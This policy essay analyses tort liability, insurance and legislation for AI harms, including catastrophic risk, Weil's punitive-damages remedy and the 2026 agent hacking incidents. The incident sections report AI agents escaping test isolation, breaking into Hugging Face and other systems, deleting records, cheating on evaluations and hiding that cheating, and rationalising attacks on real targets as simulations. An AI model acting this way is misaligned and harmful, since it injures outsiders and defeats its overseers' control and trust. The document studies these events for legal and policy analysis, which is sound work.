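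American soldiers on active duty cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can, so comparing the two groups helps test how the threat of damages affects care. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of the care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits therefore seems wasted.

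Two other studies are directly relevant to companies that cannot pay damages. A 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold some American parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that the affected subsidiaries then released 5% to 9% more toxic emissions, apparently because they invested less in pollution controls. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers guarantee in advance that they could pay for environmental damage. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

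These results support Shavell's theory, since companies took less care when they could avoid paying for harm and more when they could not. But the effects are mostly modest, and all of the studies concern harms common enough for researchers to count, so they cannot show how a developer would respond to the threat of damages for something that has never happened.

### Weil's remedy: large awards for small disasters

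In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore wants courts to charge developers for risking a catastrophe before one happens, when a smaller incident shows that they took that risk. Courts would do this through *punitive damages*, which they can award on top of compensation.

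His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred of them become ill. If they sued, the company would pay for their injuries, plus an amount that reflected how much worse such a system might have behaved.

In the worked example, the developer saves $25 million by taking care when it ought to save $500 million, so it lacks $475 million of incentive. Suppose the same model also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller warning incident, and the same $200 million precaution halves it to 5%. The punitive award that closes the gap is:

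5% × award = $475 million

award = $9.5 billion

The developer could pay this from its $50 billion. Taking care now saves it $475 million in expected punitive damages and $25 million in expected losses from the catastrophe. This restores the full $500 million incentive, so the developer takes the precaution.

The award does not have to be exact. Any award above $3.5 billion would make this precaution worth buying, although a more expensive one might require the full award. Weil argues that juries need only be right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. For the same reason, the threat can work without a warning incident, and ideally the developer would be careful enough never to pay.

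### What has to be true for the remedy to work

*Weil's scheme works only if a warning is likely to come before a catastrophe.* If the chance of a warning were 1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the developer does not have. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* that his scheme fails for risks that are unlikely to give a warning. An AI system that tried to escape human control might fail the first time, which would serve as a warning. Deliberate misuse is less likely to give one, because the first person to succeed in making a biological weapon with a model's help may cause the catastrophe.

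*The warning and the catastrophe have to share a cause.* Suppose a cheap filter cut the chance of a warning from 10% to 1% but did nothing about the catastrophe. With the filter in place, the $200 million precaution would save the developer only $72.5 million, so the developer would buy the filter and skip the precaution. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the warnings without doing much about the larger danger. He would reserve the heaviest awards for harms whose best remedy would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That is sensible, but a jury would have to decide which harms qualify after hearing experts on each side disagree.

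*Someone has to sue.* Some warnings, like the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted, give nobody a reason to sue. Shavell's standard answer is to divide the damages by the probability that the injurer will have to pay them. If half of all warnings led to an award, each award would have to be $19 billion. If only one in five did, each would have to be $47.5 billion, nearly everything the developer owns.

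*Judges have to allow the award.* At present they almost certainly would not. American courts generally require proof of malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and both are much harder to prove than negligence. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. If the victims of the clinical trial received $100 million, that limit would allow about $900 million in punitive damages. This would add only $45 million to the developer's incentive, and the developer would still skip the precaution.

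Weil says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. The closest may be *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because TXO's scheme could have cost Alliance, a party to the lawsuit, millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly all the victims of a catastrophe.

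Weil does not expect courts to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness by themselves. A legislature could remove it and give companies clear notice, which might also help with the constitutional objection. It would also need to change how damages for a death are calculated, because in almost every state they ignore what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Weil admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he hopes they might if the alternative were a ban on advanced models, since liability is the milder step.

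In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), Weil still argues that liability should be the main tool of AI policy. He is answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use it mostly to fill gaps until regulators act. Their view takes better account of the obstacles to liability, at least for harms that no company could pay for.

### Compulsory insurance and what insurers exclude

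A legislature could instead require developers to buy insurance. Weil proposes this too, and would require more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer would need an insurer to accept the risk before training or releasing a model, which would give a more cautious party a say in the decision.

In theory, insurance works very well. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion and could see the developer's precautions would charge about $1 billion without the extra care and $500 million with it. The $500 million saving would lead the developer to take the extra care, and no court would have to assess a hypothetical disaster.

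But no insurer sells that much cover. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, roughly enough to compensate for 1,000 deaths. Adding a $10 billion policy to the developer's own assets would raise the developer's incentive from $25 million to $30 million. Shavell also warns that if an insurer cannot observe its customer's precautions, full cover leaves the customer with little reason to take any. An insurer would therefore need access to a developer's tests and security, much as an outside auditor does.

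Some insurers are reducing their exposure instead. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general business liability policies. Lloyd's of London has required its insurers since 2023 to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but the sums are small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for such risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought that figure was too high.

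The insurers' caution is understandable. Car accidents are mostly independent of each other, so premiums from many drivers can pay for the few who crash. But a fault in a popular AI model could injure thousands of its users in the same week.

Compulsory insurance would help more with ordinary injuries caused by small companies. If the law had required Character Technologies to hold a $250 million policy, several families could have recovered large sums from the insurer after the bankruptcy. The Texas study suggests that such a rule can also improve safety, though some small companies would have to leave the business.

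### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry has the best-known arrangement for an accident that no ordinary insurer would cover in full. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every such operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what else victims need.

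The second layer gives each company a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety. It also raises more money than any single operator would have. But it has never been used, because claims from the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, came to only about $71 million. A much worse accident would exhaust the fund. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

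A similar fund for AI would have to rely on far fewer companies. Operators of more than 90 American reactors contribute to the nuclear fund, whereas five frontier AI developers would have to promise over $3 billion each to raise $16 billion. They could probably afford it, but the fund would cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion catastrophe, leaving taxpayers or victims to bear the rest.

Congress also never relied on the fund to make reactors safe. Weil observes that nuclear liability is not really meant to change companies' incentives, and that the United States depends mostly on strict safety regulation. If a legislature copied the limit on liability but not the licensing, it would protect AI developers without the controls that justify that protection. Illinois's SB 3444 would give developers immunity in return for published reports, without requiring licensing or insurance.

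### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute wants to remove the limits on liability. Its model state bill, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, would declare the training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts already apply to blasting. As under the CLAIM Act draft, reasonable care would be no defence. Victims would also not have to prove a defect.

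The bill would apply when a developer's models caused any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Only developers that had used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run would be liable. If several had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. Deployers and users would be exempt under this bill but not under other laws. For five years after release, a developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

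This would help victims a lot, because they could rarely obtain the evidence needed to prove negligence, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes the danger as harm that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". A developer could not absorb it either, and the bill does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. The developer in the worked example would still gain only $25 million from care that is worth $500 million to society. The thresholds also exclude the smaller warning incidents on which Weil's remedy depends.

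The bill might work best for harms that fall short of what most people would call a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute counts deaths and injuries over any 12-month period, not just those from a single event. If lawyers could prove that one developer's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, the developer would be strictly liable for all of them. At $10 million each, the damages would be $1 billion. A large developer could pay that much, so it would have good reason to avoid the liability.

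## Who is responsible when an AI agent does harm that nobody intended

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers without being told to. The break-ins appear to have injured nobody, so they are the kind of smaller incident that Weil wants courts to treat as a warning. But a court can award damages only against someone who is legally responsible, and in case D it is hard to say who that is. The word "misuse" doesn't describe the case well either, because no person chose this harm.

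### The break-ins of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the tests with reduced safeguards, on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck got onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained login details. They also entered an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. In effect they were cheating on the test, but most already had the right answers and the break-in did not raise their scores.

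Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents also spent days trying to hide how they had cheated.

OpenAI concluded that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Its own timeline also suggests carelessness. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, neither of which should have been possible. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed some of the gaps without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. METR and another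 research group, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May.

Other incidents came to light later. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into a non-public Australian government health portal and leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

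OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It announced three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In each, an outside partner had built a cybersecurity test, and the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access when in fact a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic describes them as follows:

| Model | Who was affected | How the model treated signs that the target was real |
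|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed malicious software it had published, and a security company whose database it entered | Kept saying that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with a name like the fictional target's; the model copied user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Holders of unrelated accounts | Stopped its attack once it realised they were real |
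| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other outside organisations | Not yet analysed in depth; it had tried and failed to abandon the task |

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because, it said, Claude believed its targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still attacked, though it more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything.

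In July, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). As in Anthropic's own tests, the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The human mistakes differed. OpenAI missed warnings, someone left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, and AISI chose to connect its test. But nobody in these cases asked a model to attack an outsider.

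### Why the main hacking statute fits badly

A person who had done what OpenAI's agents did would be in serious trouble. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, told senators to take the published reports and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like an indictment that included a confession, as Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports. But the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on the defendant's state of mind. Its principal offences include:

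- intentionally gaining access to a computer without authorisation and obtaining information;
- gaining such access with intent to defraud;
- knowingly transmitting code and intentionally causing damage with it;
- intentionally gaining access without authorisation and recklessly causing damage.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert, see the most promise in the last of these. A prosecutor could argue that a company was reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the outside world. But recklessness in this offence concerns only the damage. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* objects that someone must still have gained access intentionally, which seems right on the statute's wording. Nobody at OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was involved until the attack was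 over.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which software did harm that its sender had not planned. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a claim proceed over a remote update that had allegedly damaged a car's system. Neither court had to look for intent in the software itself, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers and Porsche meant to send the update.

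Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider charges under the present statute. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks companies can no longer plead ignorance, since they have now seen their agents do this several times. This argument has some force, but knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from intending one to break into Hugging Face. That knowledge is better evidence of recklessness, and the Act has no offence of recklessly letting software gain access.

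Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over a violation, so they face the same difficulty. A California lawsuit may test a similar state law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports. The California statute mostly punishes people who "knowingly" gain access, so the parties will probably argue about whose knowledge counts.

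### The Senate hearing of 30 September

A day later Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" held by a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. Sam Altman declined an invitation to appear. Ohm, the only law professor among the five witnesses, expected more from civil law than criminal law, because negligence and product liability do not require proof that anyone meant to hack. He also told Liu that a statute would be preferable, and that courts would otherwise produce "a lot of confusing case law".

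Ohm made two main proposals on liability, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The first was for Congress to amend the hacking statute so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The second was for Congress to make developers and deployers strictly liable when an agent causes serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

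Gabriel Weil warned of a gap where an agent's act leaves no one liable. It arises when nobody intended the break-in, so there is no crime, and every company took reasonable care, so there is no negligence. Nobody can sue the agent, which owns nothing. OpenAI's conduct in July may not fall into this gap, because a jury could well find that the company should have acted on what its staff saw in May. A company that had made every reasonable effort to contain its agents would be a better example.

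The senators disagreed more about whether to regulate at all than about liability. According to Roll Call, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. The same division appeared two months later, when House Democrats sought new rules and Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing ones (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). That complaint is reasonable about consumer protection law, but the hacking statute is hard to enforce against a company that lacked intent.

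### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, outlines the bill's main terms.

An operator, the person or company running the agent, would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Before the announcement, Hawley had described a broader aim of making users liable for reckless deployment, Roll Call reports. A company that ignored an obvious risk but sincerely expected its agent to behave would be reckless, yet it might not have known that the agent would cause damage. The knowledge requirement would probably have protected OpenAI, as an operator, in July.

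A developer would face the same kinds of liability if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Frontier developers measure that ability before they release a model, so they could hardly deny knowing, and the dispute would be over whether the safeguards were reasonable. This would close much of the gap in the present statute, because liability would not require anyone to have intended the break-in.

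It would also make something close to ordinary negligence a crime. Murphy has said executives might go to prison. American law usually reserves prison for people who at least knew they were taking a risk, although Congress has made exceptions, such as for negligent water pollution. Another exception might be justified because a fine may mean little to a very rich company. The argument against it is that executives should be able to tell in advance what would be a crime, which is hard while engineers still disagree about what a reasonable safeguard is.

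The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could both prosecute, including for attempts and conspiracies. State officials do not normally prosecute federal crimes, but giving them this power would keep an administration friendly to the industry from blocking every case.

The bill covers only hacking. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly spent a user's money without permission, which is an unintended harm but not hacking.

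### Three ways to fill the gap

Suppose a laboratory trains a model. A software firm turns it into an agent that manages office computers and decides what the agent can access. A chain of dental clinics runs the agent and asks it to find some missing invoices. The agent breaks into a supplier's computer to look for them and deletes records there, which costs the supplier $400,000.

| Rule | What the supplier has to prove | Who would probably pay | If all three companies took care |
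|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | That a company was careless and this caused the break-in | Whichever was careless | Nobody pays |
| Employer analogy | That an employee who did the same would have committed a legal wrong as part of the job | The clinics, or whoever else controlled the agent | That company still pays |
| Strict liability | That the agent caused the loss | Whoever the statute names | That company still pays |

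Under a negligence rule, the supplier might argue that the laboratory knew of this tendency and gave no warning, that the software firm gave the agent far more access than it needed, or that the clinics ignored alerts. The rule is attractive because it makes each company answer for its own mistakes. But the supplier, which had nothing to do with the agent, has to find out what happened inside three businesses. American courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

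Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, according to Axios. The inference is harder with three companies, because the break-in does not show which of them was careless. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had handled him to explain their conduct. A legislature could do something similar for agents. The Future of Life Institute has proposed presuming negligence when certain advanced models cause harm, unless the company proves otherwise.

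Employers are normally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was not careless. For example, a delivery company pays when its driver hits a cyclist on a delivery. The rule fits the agents in the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI built them, ran them and set their tasks. Ohm's exercise of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" relies on the same comparison.

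The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out a technical obstacle. The employer pays only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. The institute proposes giving agents such duties. A legislature could instead tell courts to ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been at fault, but the institute worries that this would make courts overlook real differences between people and AI systems. Anthropic's experience supports the worry, at least for wrongs that depend on what the wrongdoer knew. The company had the models' full written reasoning and still changed its mind in six weeks about what Claude had believed.

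The analogy also fits the supplier's claim poorly. The clinics gave the order, so they look most like the employer, though they know least about the agent. The software firm might resemble an agency that sends out a temporary worker, in which case courts usually ask who controlled the work. An employer can also avoid liability if the employee was pursuing their own purposes. Searching for invoices is clearly part of the job, but OpenAI found that some of its agents had stopped working on their tasks and were gathering access for the group. A lawyer could argue that those agents were acting outside their employment.

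Strict liability avoids these questions, but lawmakers still have to choose who is liable. The CLAIM Act draft and the SAFE AI Act draft would both make the developer liable, so the supplier would sue the laboratory even if the software firm's choices had caused most of the harm. Ohm's proposal would also make deployers liable, but it covers only grave physical harm and critical infrastructure, so the supplier would recover nothing, and Hugging Face probably wouldn't either.

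A combination seems fairest. The supplier could collect from any of the three companies without proving fault, and the companies could then divide the loss according to fault or as their contracts provide. The companies chose to do business with one another and could bargain over the risk, whereas the supplier could not. However, the clinics might have to pay for the laboratory's mistake if the other two were bankrupt or abroad. Insurance could cover a loss of $400,000, but not a catastrophic one.

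All three rules are useless to a victim who does not know whose agent caused the harm. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed the intrusion, according to Cohen and colleagues. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill that would have a federal agency write standards for identifying agents and keeping tamper-proof records of what they do. Most companies could ignore the standards, but such records would help any of the three rules work.

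### Would liability discourage testing or disclosure?

Developers test whether models can hack because they and the public need to know. If an accident during a test can lead to a lawsuit or a prosecution, a developer may test less, and may also stop looking for past accidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and later widened the search to 481 million, although a cautious lawyer might have advised against searching at all. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

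The worry about testing is the weaker half of this objection. Nobody proposes to punish a test that stays inside the laboratory, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been isolated as intended. A developer that skipped the test would also risk selling a model with dangerous behaviour it had never discovered, and then facing claims from its customers' victims. Under a negligence rule, careful testing is a defence. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments before they reduce any safeguards, a good practice for liability law to encourage.

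The worry about disclosure is more serious, because liability rewards silence when victims have noticed nothing. But companies also stay silent without liability. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software library, to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The paper suggests that unclear reporting rules may be part of the reason. A clear duty to report, with a heavier penalty for hiding an incident than for having one, would reduce the incentive to stay silent.

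Lawmakers could also reduce the punishment for companies that come forward, without weakening victims' claims. American pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of aviation rules can usually avoid a penalty, though not if they caused a crash or committed a crime. The Justice Department already has a policy, which Bailey helped develop, of not prosecuting good-faith security research. A similar policy for AI testing could excuse a developer that had isolated its computers properly and reported the escape at once, but it should not excuse one that had seen its agents on the internet six weeks earlier and continued testing.

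Outside testers need more protection than developers do. Under the Hawley and Murphy bill, a non-profit that tests a developer's model is the operator, and one large claim could force the non-profit to close. If such groups stopped testing, the public would have to rely on developers' own reports. The developer could agree to cover claims against the tester unless the tester had been reckless, since the developer gains most from the test and can best afford the loss.

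## How the two kinds of rule compare, and whether they help or hinder each other

Legislators mostly wrote the laws on catastrophic risk and the laws on misuse separately, so some harms come under both and others under neither. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer without being told to, the harm may be too small for the catastrophic-risk laws and too accidental for the misuse laws.

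| | Rules on misuse and harmful outputs | Rules on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | A forbidden act or image, an injury, or offering a certain kind of product | Training a model above a computing threshold; in the US, the heavier duties also need high revenue |
| When it acts | Mostly after harm, though tool bans and chatbot duties apply earlier | During development, at release and after an incident |
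| Whom it binds | Users, platforms, deployers, and developers of any size | A few frontier developers |
| What someone has to prove | In a lawsuit, usually carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the injury; in a prosecution, usually intent | That the developer failed to do something the law requires, such as publish, follow its framework or report |
| Who enforces it | Victims, prosecutors, consumer regulators, state attorneys general | State attorneys general in the US; the European Commission in the EU |
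| What the remedy is | Compensation, prison, fines, removal of the content | Fines; in the EU, also withdrawal of the model |

The most important difference is in what has to be proved. A family that sues has to link a chatbot's words to a death, while California's attorney general can fine a developer under SB 53 for ignoring its own safety framework, even if nobody was hurt. This is close to Shavell's division, in which lawsuits deal with ordinary accidents and regulation deals with disasters.

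The frontier laws also resemble each other far more than the everyday rules do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states that have enacted one. Of the three laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### The four cases under both kinds of rule

| Case | Rules on misuse and harmful outputs | Rules on catastrophic risk | How often caught |
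|---|---|---|---|
| A: a user makes and posts a sexual image of a real person | Often a crime; platforms must remove it | Far below the thresholds | Once |
| B: a chatbot encourages self-harm | Crisis protocols in some states; lawsuits over the product | Nothing in California; possibly a report under the EU's Code of Practice | Once in California, perhaps twice in the EU |
| C: a criminal gets help with a biological weapon | The criminal can go to prison | The developer must assess and plan for the risk | Twice |
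| C: a criminal directs a model through a cyberattack | The criminal can go to prison | Apparently outside SB 53; within the EU's Code | Once in California, twice in the EU |
| D: an agent breaks into a computer unprompted | The hacking statute fits badly; a victim may be able to sue for negligence | In California, seldom reportable unless someone is hurt | Sometimes not at all |

Victims can go uncompensated even when both kinds of rule apply. Both cover the biological weapon in case C, because the criminal and the developer each have a duty. But if the criminal has no money and the developer faithfully followed a poor plan, the victims get nothing under either rule.

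Case D has an exception, because the state frontier laws also cover incidents in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, so the Hugging Face break-in might have been reportable for that reason. If an agent did the same damage openly, the incident would be less likely to be reportable.

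### Widespread harm below the thresholds

If criminals used AI to take $300 from each of 5 million people, the scheme would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The losses would total $1.5 billion, above the law's $1 billion threshold, but they would not come from a single incident, and the criminals would be directing the model. Hardly any victims would sue individually over $300. That would leave fraud prosecutions, which depend on finding the criminals, and perhaps a class action against whoever supplied the tool.

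Some harms are even harder to classify. If millions of teenagers each become somewhat lonelier because they talk to a chatbot instead of their friends, there may be no incident, no unlawful message and no injury that a court would recognise. Only the chatbot laws address this, through measures such as time limits, and nobody has shown that those measures work. Discrimination law already forbids bias in hiring, but a rejected applicant may never learn that a program made the decision.

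Legislators could bring more of these harms under the frontier laws by counting injuries that add up over time. A federal draft of June 2026, discussed below, came closer to this. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that its definition of catastrophic risk did not require a single incident, though the draft still covered only certain kinds of harm. Lowering the thresholds until every widespread harm counted would be a mistake, because a plan designed to prevent epidemics is poorly suited to preventing loneliness. Public enforcers who can sue on behalf of many people with small losses seem a better answer.

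### Whether everyday rules prepare governments for a catastrophe

Supporters of everyday rules can argue that preventing catastrophes will require records of what goes wrong, officials who understand AI, and companies used to testing their products, and that everyday rules produce all three. The argument is stronger for some of these than for others.

The records are the weakest part at present. In California, chatbot operators will report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, while frontier developers report safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Victims whose images stay online complain to the Federal Trade Commission. The same fault may cause different harms. For example, safeguards that weaken over a long conversation could endanger a suicidal teenager and also help someone patiently asking about pathogens. An official would not discover that fault from California's chatbot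 reports, which mainly count referrals. To find it, someone would need reports that describe how a safeguard failed, and would have to read the different agencies' reports together.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives a good reason for governments to start building expertise early. He argues that AI may require serious federal intervention within ten years, possibly within two, and that no government can build the necessary skill in a few months. But he wants officials to gain it by overseeing frontier models. Staff who check whether a website removed a picture within 48 hours will learn little about measuring a model's capabilities in biology. Enforcing the EU's ban on tools that undress people in images is more useful training, because officials have to judge whether a model's safeguards match the state of the art.

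The argument is strongest for testing. Everyday failures are common, so a company can compare its test results with what happens after release and learn whether its tests work, which it cannot do for engineered epidemics. What it learns may not carry over completely, since a filter that works for distressed teenagers may fail against a determined expert. But a company should not be trusted to predict rare failures if its tests cannot predict common ones.

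Liability for harm may also make advance oversight work better. OpenAI has proposed a federal system of outside assessment for frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology comments that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give the other duties consequences, but complains that OpenAI's plan states this only as a principle. Bullock makes a similar point about Illinois, where the developer will pay its own auditor. He expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome, with little to discourage developers from hiring a lenient one except the possibility of a lawsuit after something goes wrong. Advance oversight can also help liability claims, because a family suing a developer could use a published safety framework as evidence of what the company knew it ought to do.

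### Whether concern about one displaces concern about the other

Critics of the frontier laws often say that talk of human extinction distracts from the people AI is hurting now. Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

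This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. It fits research on other subjects. For example, Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents and found little sign that worry about climate change fell when the Covid-19 pandemic arrived. But reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage, and legislators are short of time, staff and votes rather than public worry.

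Legislation so far gives little sign that concern about catastrophic risks has displaced work on other harms. Twelve states have laws on companion chatbots, and three have laws on frontier models. Congress has made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes but has passed no general law on frontier models. California's governor signed SB 53, on frontier models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks apart in 2025. In December 2025, Congress passed a defence bill with provisions on military AI, and a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harm to children, including harm from chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

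Unlike a committee, the full House cannot handle many bills at once, so if bills displace one another, it probably happens on the House floor, where party leaders choose which bills get a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The House did find time for the KIDS Act that summer, which suggests that child safety was not displaced. All of this is weak evidence either way, because nobody can observe which bills would have passed if legislators had worried less about other issues.

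Lawmakers can even use past failures to address everyday harm to argue for acting on catastrophic risk. Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, writes of Congress's record, "We failed on social media (and still are)", and gives this as a reason not to let AI companies regulate themselves.

### The Great American AI Act

The clearest conflict between the two kinds of rule came from a political bargain. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption of state AI laws, and Bullock reports that Trahan backed the bill because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The draft would have set federal rules for frontier models, including outside audits every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law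 "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

The draft expressly kept state laws on how people use and offer AI, along with laws that apply to everyone. It also kept common-law claims, which judges have developed through lawsuits, including product liability, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*. In principle this separates the two kinds of rule, since the federal government would oversee development to prevent catastrophes, and states and courts would handle cases where people are hurt when companies and users use models.

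In practice it is hard to regulate what a model does without regulating how a company makes it. The draft defined development to include choosing what to train a model for, training it, fine-tuning it and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. Those steps include most of what a developer can do to stop a chatbot from flirting with children. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that many state laws do not separate development from deployment.

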